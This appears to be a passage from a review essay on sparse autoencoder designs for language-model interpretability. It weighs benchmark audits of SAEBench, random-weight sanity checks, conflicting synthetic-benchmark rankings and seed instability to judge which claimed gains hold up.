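| Feature anchoring | Polysemantic, dead and absorbed latents | The objective has many solutions and partial minima | Anchored latents should help the others | Held, with small gains on synthetic data |
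| Reweighted loss | Incomplete recovery of features | Overlapping features cancel | Rarer features should be easier to recover, and weighting should help when they are common | Both held on synthetic data |

None of these designs is ad hoc in Smid's sense, since each came with a reason it should work. They also led to more numerous and more specific predictions than the earlier repairs. TopK's inventors could say only that a fixed $k$ was probably not ideal, while Hindupur and colleagues could predict which concepts it would handle poorly and how large $k$ would have to be.

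Most of the successes of the theory-led designs came from artificial data that researchers built to satisfy their own assumptions. These results are better evidence that the deductions were correct than that language models have the assumed structure. The Matryoshka SAE, which began as a repair for a known defect, has better evidence from language models because it improved probing and concept removal on benchmarks that others could apply to any design. By Lakatos's standard, the theory-led designs are theoretically progressive, but their empirical progress is mostly confined to toy settings.

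Theory was most useful where one of its predictions failed. The claim that matching pursuit recovers hierarchical features was specific enough for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to test against known features. The claim failed, and the failure pointed to overlap between directions as the cause. The same experiment might not have refuted a vaguer claim, such as that the method produces better latents.

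Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude more broadly that the bottleneck is SAE architectures and training, not the linear representation hypothesis, because every design they tested fell short on synthetic data whose features are linear directions. This follows for their data, but for language models their result shows only that a failed SAE is poor evidence against the hypothesis, since SAEs fail even when it is true. Hindupur and colleagues doubt the hypothesis because of separate findings, such as circular features, which the synthetic data leave out.

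## Whether the reported gains hold up

Much of the evidence from language models for Matryoshka SAEs and the repairs that followed consists of scores on one benchmark, SAEBench. In 2026, one researcher audited SAEBench, and a separate team compared trained SAEs with versions that had some weights frozen at random values. Both found that the scores are weaker evidence than SAE designers had assumed.

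### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench measures reconstruction and absorption, and includes an unlearning test for chat models. Its other five measures test how well latents match concepts that people recognise. SAEBench later gained sae-probes, a larger version of its probing test that uses tasks Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had collected.

| Measure | Material or procedure | What a high score should mean |
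|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Five datasets | A few latents capture the concept |
| sae-probes | 113 tasks, with more careful tuning of each classifier | The same |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Two datasets | Switching off a few latents removes an unwanted signal |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Two datasets | Switching off a few latents damages the classifier for one class and spares the others |
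| Automated interpretability | 1,000 random latents | Latents have meanings that fit in a short description |
| RAVEL | Replace some latent values for one entity, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo | Researchers can change the city's country without changing its language |

The SCR score measures how much of the accuracy gap between a biased classifier and an unbiased one closes when selected latents are switched off. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is male and everyone else is female. On people whose gender and profession are unrelated, it is right 60% of the time, while a classifier trained on unbiased data is right 90% of the time. If switching off ten gender latents raises the biased classifier to 72%, that closes 12 points of the 30-point gap, so the score is 0.4.

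### An audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited the six measures in the table. He left out absorption because it diagnoses a single defect, and unlearning because it needs chat models. He tested the other measures by repeating them on the same SAE, following them during training, and applying them to artificial data with known features.

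For the repetitions, he scored a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores is noise. If their standard deviation is $s$, two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each must differ by more than

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The factor $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

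| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |

At TPP's standard setting of ten latents, a difference between SAEs must be larger than the average score to exceed the noise. OrtSAE beat BatchTopK on SCR by 0.014 on Gemma 2 2B. If the SCR threshold applies to that SAE and setting, this lead would be within the noise, but the Matryoshka lead of 0.077 in the same comparison would not. Thresholds vary, though, and Chanin found that the noise in a measure can differ by a factor of two between SAEs.

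The second test tracks scores through training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points. A measure of quality should rise as an SAE learns. Most measures did, but TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents switched off, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with ten switched off. He takes this as a clear sign that the two measures are faulty.

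Another possible explanation for the fall in SCR is that the SAEs really did get worse at isolating an unwanted signal. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it might increase during training, and an SAE that absorbs more should be worse at this task. Measuring absorption at the same 28 points would show whether it increased. Even if it did, SCR would still be unreliable as a general measure of quality, because it also failed on artificial data, where Chanin knew the right answer.

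For that third lens he used SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of them belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific feature can occur only with its parent, and an average input contains 34 features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. To measure quality, the benchmark pairs each latent with a different true feature, matching them as closely as possible, and averages the cosine similarities to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

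Chanin built artificial counterparts of sparse probing, TPP and SCR and applied them to 35 SAEs, made up of five designs, each at seven levels of L0. He then used rank correlation to compare each measure's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

| Measure | Rank correlation with MCC |
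|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations of features | 0.87 |
| TPP, ten latents | −0.03 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 |

SCR looks acceptable at ten latents, but a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three variations of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, although each variation had only five trained SAEs. TPP tracked quality better on features that the SAEs had no room for than on features they could have learned. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

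His result may explain why SCR and TPP gave different best weights for the reweighted Matryoshka SAEs. If neither measure reliably tracks quality, that would be enough to explain the difference.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

SAE designers usually compare versions that differ by one setting. To imitate this, Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner levels each training step drew at random (one to four). He trained each kind from three random seeds and recorded 34 scores, counting a measure once for each of its settings. He then divided the variation in each score into parts due to the design, the seed and fluctuations during training.

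The design accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. In simulations, random noise exceeded that share less than once in a thousand tries. Four of the seven were reconstruction statistics, among which Chanin counts the share of live latents. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL. For SCR at ten latents, the design accounted for 9%, the seed for 45% and fluctuations for 46%, so a ranking of versions trained once each would mostly reflect the seed and fluctuations.

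Agreement between measures also depended on how much the SAEs differed. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 on the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs from the long training runs, but only 0.08, close to no agreement, on the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. On those four, the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated, at −0.4. These figures are coarse because each group has only four SAEs, but the fall from 0.44 to 0.08 matches the other results.

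The experiment shows that SAEBench can't reliably distinguish between close variants, but the four Matryoshka SAEs may have been about equally good. Their order by reconstruction error was the same for every seed, so they did differ in that respect, but nobody knows whether their latents differed in quality.

Chanin also deliberately damaged a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B by shuffling its decoder, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes and automated interpretability scores did not change, because these measures use only the encoder. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the TPP and SCR scores fell to about zero.

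The probing scores are among the most reliable, but they contain no information about decoder directions. TPP and SCR respond to a broken decoder but are too erratic to rank working decoders. Of the audited measures, only RAVEL is both repeatable and sensitive to the decoder, and SAEBench's version of it works only with Gemma 2 2B.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of a good score depends on what an SAE learned. The team, which had earlier designed OrtSAE, trained SAEs with parts that could not learn:

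- With a **frozen decoder**, each latent keeps a random decoder direction, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- With a **frozen encoder**, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Only its threshold and the decoder learn.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The third version came from an observation during ordinary training. A JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that SAEs reconstruct well by making small adjustments to a random dictionary.

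They trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
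| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The automated interpretability scores were 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one, from a single run with 200 latents each. The team concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs and that the standard measures cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

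The conclusion about certification is right, but "match" is too strong. The team compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but is much worse at reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen decoder equals the trained SAE on editing but is much worse at probing with five latents. Across layers and models, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better single-latent probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

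The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but it can move a long way towards one. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

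In every version, at least half of the SAE was still trainable. Chanin tested an SAE with all its weights random and a threshold set to give the same L0, and it scored far below the trained SAE on all six measures. Its probing score with five latents was still 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing, so most of a high probing score comes from having thousands of detectors to choose from.

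For the SAE variants, the size of these gaps matters most. Replacing every learned decoder direction with a random one lowers the single-latent probing score by about three points, so a new design's three-point gain on that measure is only about as large as the gap between a learned dictionary and a random one. The team asks designers to train the three baselines alongside any new SAE and report the gap on each measure.

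### One synthetic benchmark, two rankings

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

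When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were common and many were rare, as in language models, all four designs explained about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

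The team suggests that TopK's strict limit on each input leaves less room for wrong solutions that reconstruct well. One might instead suspect the data, since independent features give every input about the same number of active ones, which suits a fixed *k*. But TopK also came first when the team trained the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, where features form hierarchies. There the team measured the average best match for each true feature:

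| Design | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had reached a very different ranking on the same data. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, in direction and in when they fired, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came next, nearly equal, and the ordinary L1 design did badly. This order held when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features and the depth of the hierarchy. The two studies conflict about Matryoshka SAEs, which came first in one and last in the other, but not about plain TopK SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train.

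Several differences in method could account for this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their Matryoshka SAEs with an extra loss that revives dead latents separately at each level. They had found that the usual version of this loss produces worse SAEs, especially at low L0, where many latents in the inner levels die. They had also tuned the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data, while Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their first experiment.

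The dictionaries probably differed in size too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 4,096 latents. If each latent matched a different feature perfectly and the other features scored at chance, the average over all 16,384 features would be only about 0.35. TopK's 0.825 would therefore require a much larger dictionary, provided that the average covers every feature. A narrow SAE can do well by learning the common features cleanly, which the Matryoshka loss encourages, whereas a wide one also has to find the rare features.

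The measures would add to this difference, because MCC averages only over the latents the SAE has and matches each feature to at most one latent, while an average over all true features also penalises an SAE for those it misses. Training all five designs with both sets of methods, at two widths, would show which of these explanations is right. Until then, a ranking on SynthSAEBench reflects how a team trained its SAEs as much as it reflects the designs.

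### Tests outside the benchmark

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve classification, a task researchers might want to use them for. The study, as described in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), covered 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's own activations and another on an SAE's latents. The latents added no predictive power, even when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

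Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) got similar results in AxBench, a test with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a classifier on the activations and just asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. Prompting or fine-tuning the model also steered its output towards a concept better than increasing the value of the latent that best indicated that concept. DeepMind's negative result on harmful requests from March 2025 fits this pattern. The team that reported it had built the gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so its members had every reason to hope for a better result.

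These experiments compare SAEs with other methods, so they don't show which SAE design is best. The best evidence on whether newer designs narrow the gap comes from data where the right answer is known. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its matching feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.974. As on the chess model, the best newer design did better than the original, but a gap remained.

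Peng and colleagues explain the gap in concept detection by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This explains why SAEs should not do better, but not why they would do much worse. If a latent captured the model's own feature for a concept, little information about that concept would be missing. The poor results are therefore some evidence against the claim that latents are features, whatever they imply about SAEs as tools.

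### Different seeds and different sizes

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that training an SAE twice can give quite different dictionaries. According to Chanin, only about 30% of latents reappeared when Paulo and Belrose trained the same SAE on the same data from a different random seed. If a language model has a definite set of features and SAEs find them, the two dictionaries should be roughly the same.

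Real features could still produce this result. If a model has far more features than the SAE has latents, each run might learn a different selection of them, and the overlap should then grow as dictionaries get larger. If the latents are mostly arbitrary mixtures, there is less reason to expect the overlap to grow. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay close to where they started early in training. This fits the second possibility, because a different seed means a different starting point. The core latents of distilled Matryoshka SAEs were similarly unstable at low *k*.

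*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* argues that SAEs do not break activations into one definitive set of parts. The amount of absorption and hedging also changes with an SAE's width, so a larger SAE is not just a smaller one with more dictionary entries.

Both kinds of dependence affect comparisons between designs, because a single SAE of each design, at a single width, is only one of many possible dictionaries. Most comparisons vary L0 and some vary width, but few use enough seeds to show how much a design's score varies by chance. The reweighted Matryoshka SAEs are an exception, with ten runs for each setting.

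### What the negative results leave open

Synthetic data may not resemble a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, and that real activations may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. They argue that SynthSAEBench still sets a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real model. However, success on synthetic data does not show that an SAE will succeed on a real model. TopK had a large lead on artificial data, but when Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of TopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the frozen versions performed about as well as the fully trained ones, as with the other designs. They concluded that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified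 data.

A weak measure also does not show that a gain is absent. If SCR cannot rank SAEs, its scores cannot help decide whether Matryoshka SAEs are better at isolating a concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. In Lakatos's terms, when a measure fails, the prediction it supported is no longer corroborated, but it is not refuted either. Chanin also notes that noisy measures can hide real improvements, so a better design may have scored worse.

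Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds. They think the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, and that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody has named. Rajiv Movva and colleagues, for example, wanted to find out what makes readers click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on headlines, picked the latents that predicted engagement and used descriptions of those latents as hypotheses. Simple classifiers can't do this, because someone has to specify the concept first. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, the version of the paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues at a 2026 machine-learning conference, keeps the argument but drops "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title.

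The distinction fits the published results well, but it makes random baselines a bigger problem. A researcher looking for unknown concepts has no labels to check a latent against and has to trust its description, and latents in partly random SAEs get good descriptions too. Discovery works best where something outside the SAE can test the result, as the engagement figures do for headlines. Discovery has not been the main evidence for any of the designs discussed here, so this defence helps SAEs in general more than it helps any variant. Researchers could compare variants on discovery by giving several designs the same headlines and counting how many of the resulting hypotheses hold up on new ones.

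### Which claimed consequences survive

| Case | Consequence claimed for it | After these checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE | The L1 penalty does harm that rescaling cannot undo | Survives, because it depends on reconstruction and on board games with known properties |
| TopK rule | Less damage to the model's predictions at equal error | Survives; better recovery of features holds only on synthetic data |
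| Fixes for dead latents | Revived latents learn to represent something | Weaker, because random decoder directions also reduce the error |
| JumpReLU SAE | The window's shape hardly matters, and other step penalties are trainable | Survives, because both depend on L0 and fidelity |
| Frequency penalty | JumpReLU keeps its lead in reconstruction | Survives at one layer; the interpretability gain is doubtful |
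| Explanation of absorption | Independent features do not absorb each other, and absorption needs no L1 penalty | Survives, because the toy models had known features |
| Matryoshka SAE | Single latents detect concepts better, and researchers can remove concepts more cleanly | Detection survives in part; cleaner removal loses its support |
| Reweighted levels | No single weight suits specific features of different frequencies | Survives in the toy model; the gain on TPP does not count |
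| OrtSAE | Researchers can remove concepts more cleanly | Loses its support |
| Theory-led designs | Various predictions about artificial data | Survive where they held, but only for artificial data |

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary widely, the ordinary L1 design matched the true directions better than any other design. They could not explain this result, but it qualifies the gated SAE's entry because it suggests that the harm done by the L1 penalty depends on the data.

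The Matryoshka SAE loses the most support, because its best evidence was its SCR and TPP scores on concept removal. Its advantage in probing is better supported, since probing tracked true quality on artificial data, but the original comparison used the noisier version with five datasets. Its large reduction in absorption still stands, although absorption was the defect it was built to remove. RAVEL could be used to retest concept removal, because it responds to the decoder and gives nearly the same score each time. A fair test would compare Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs over several training seeds and include a frozen decoder for each.
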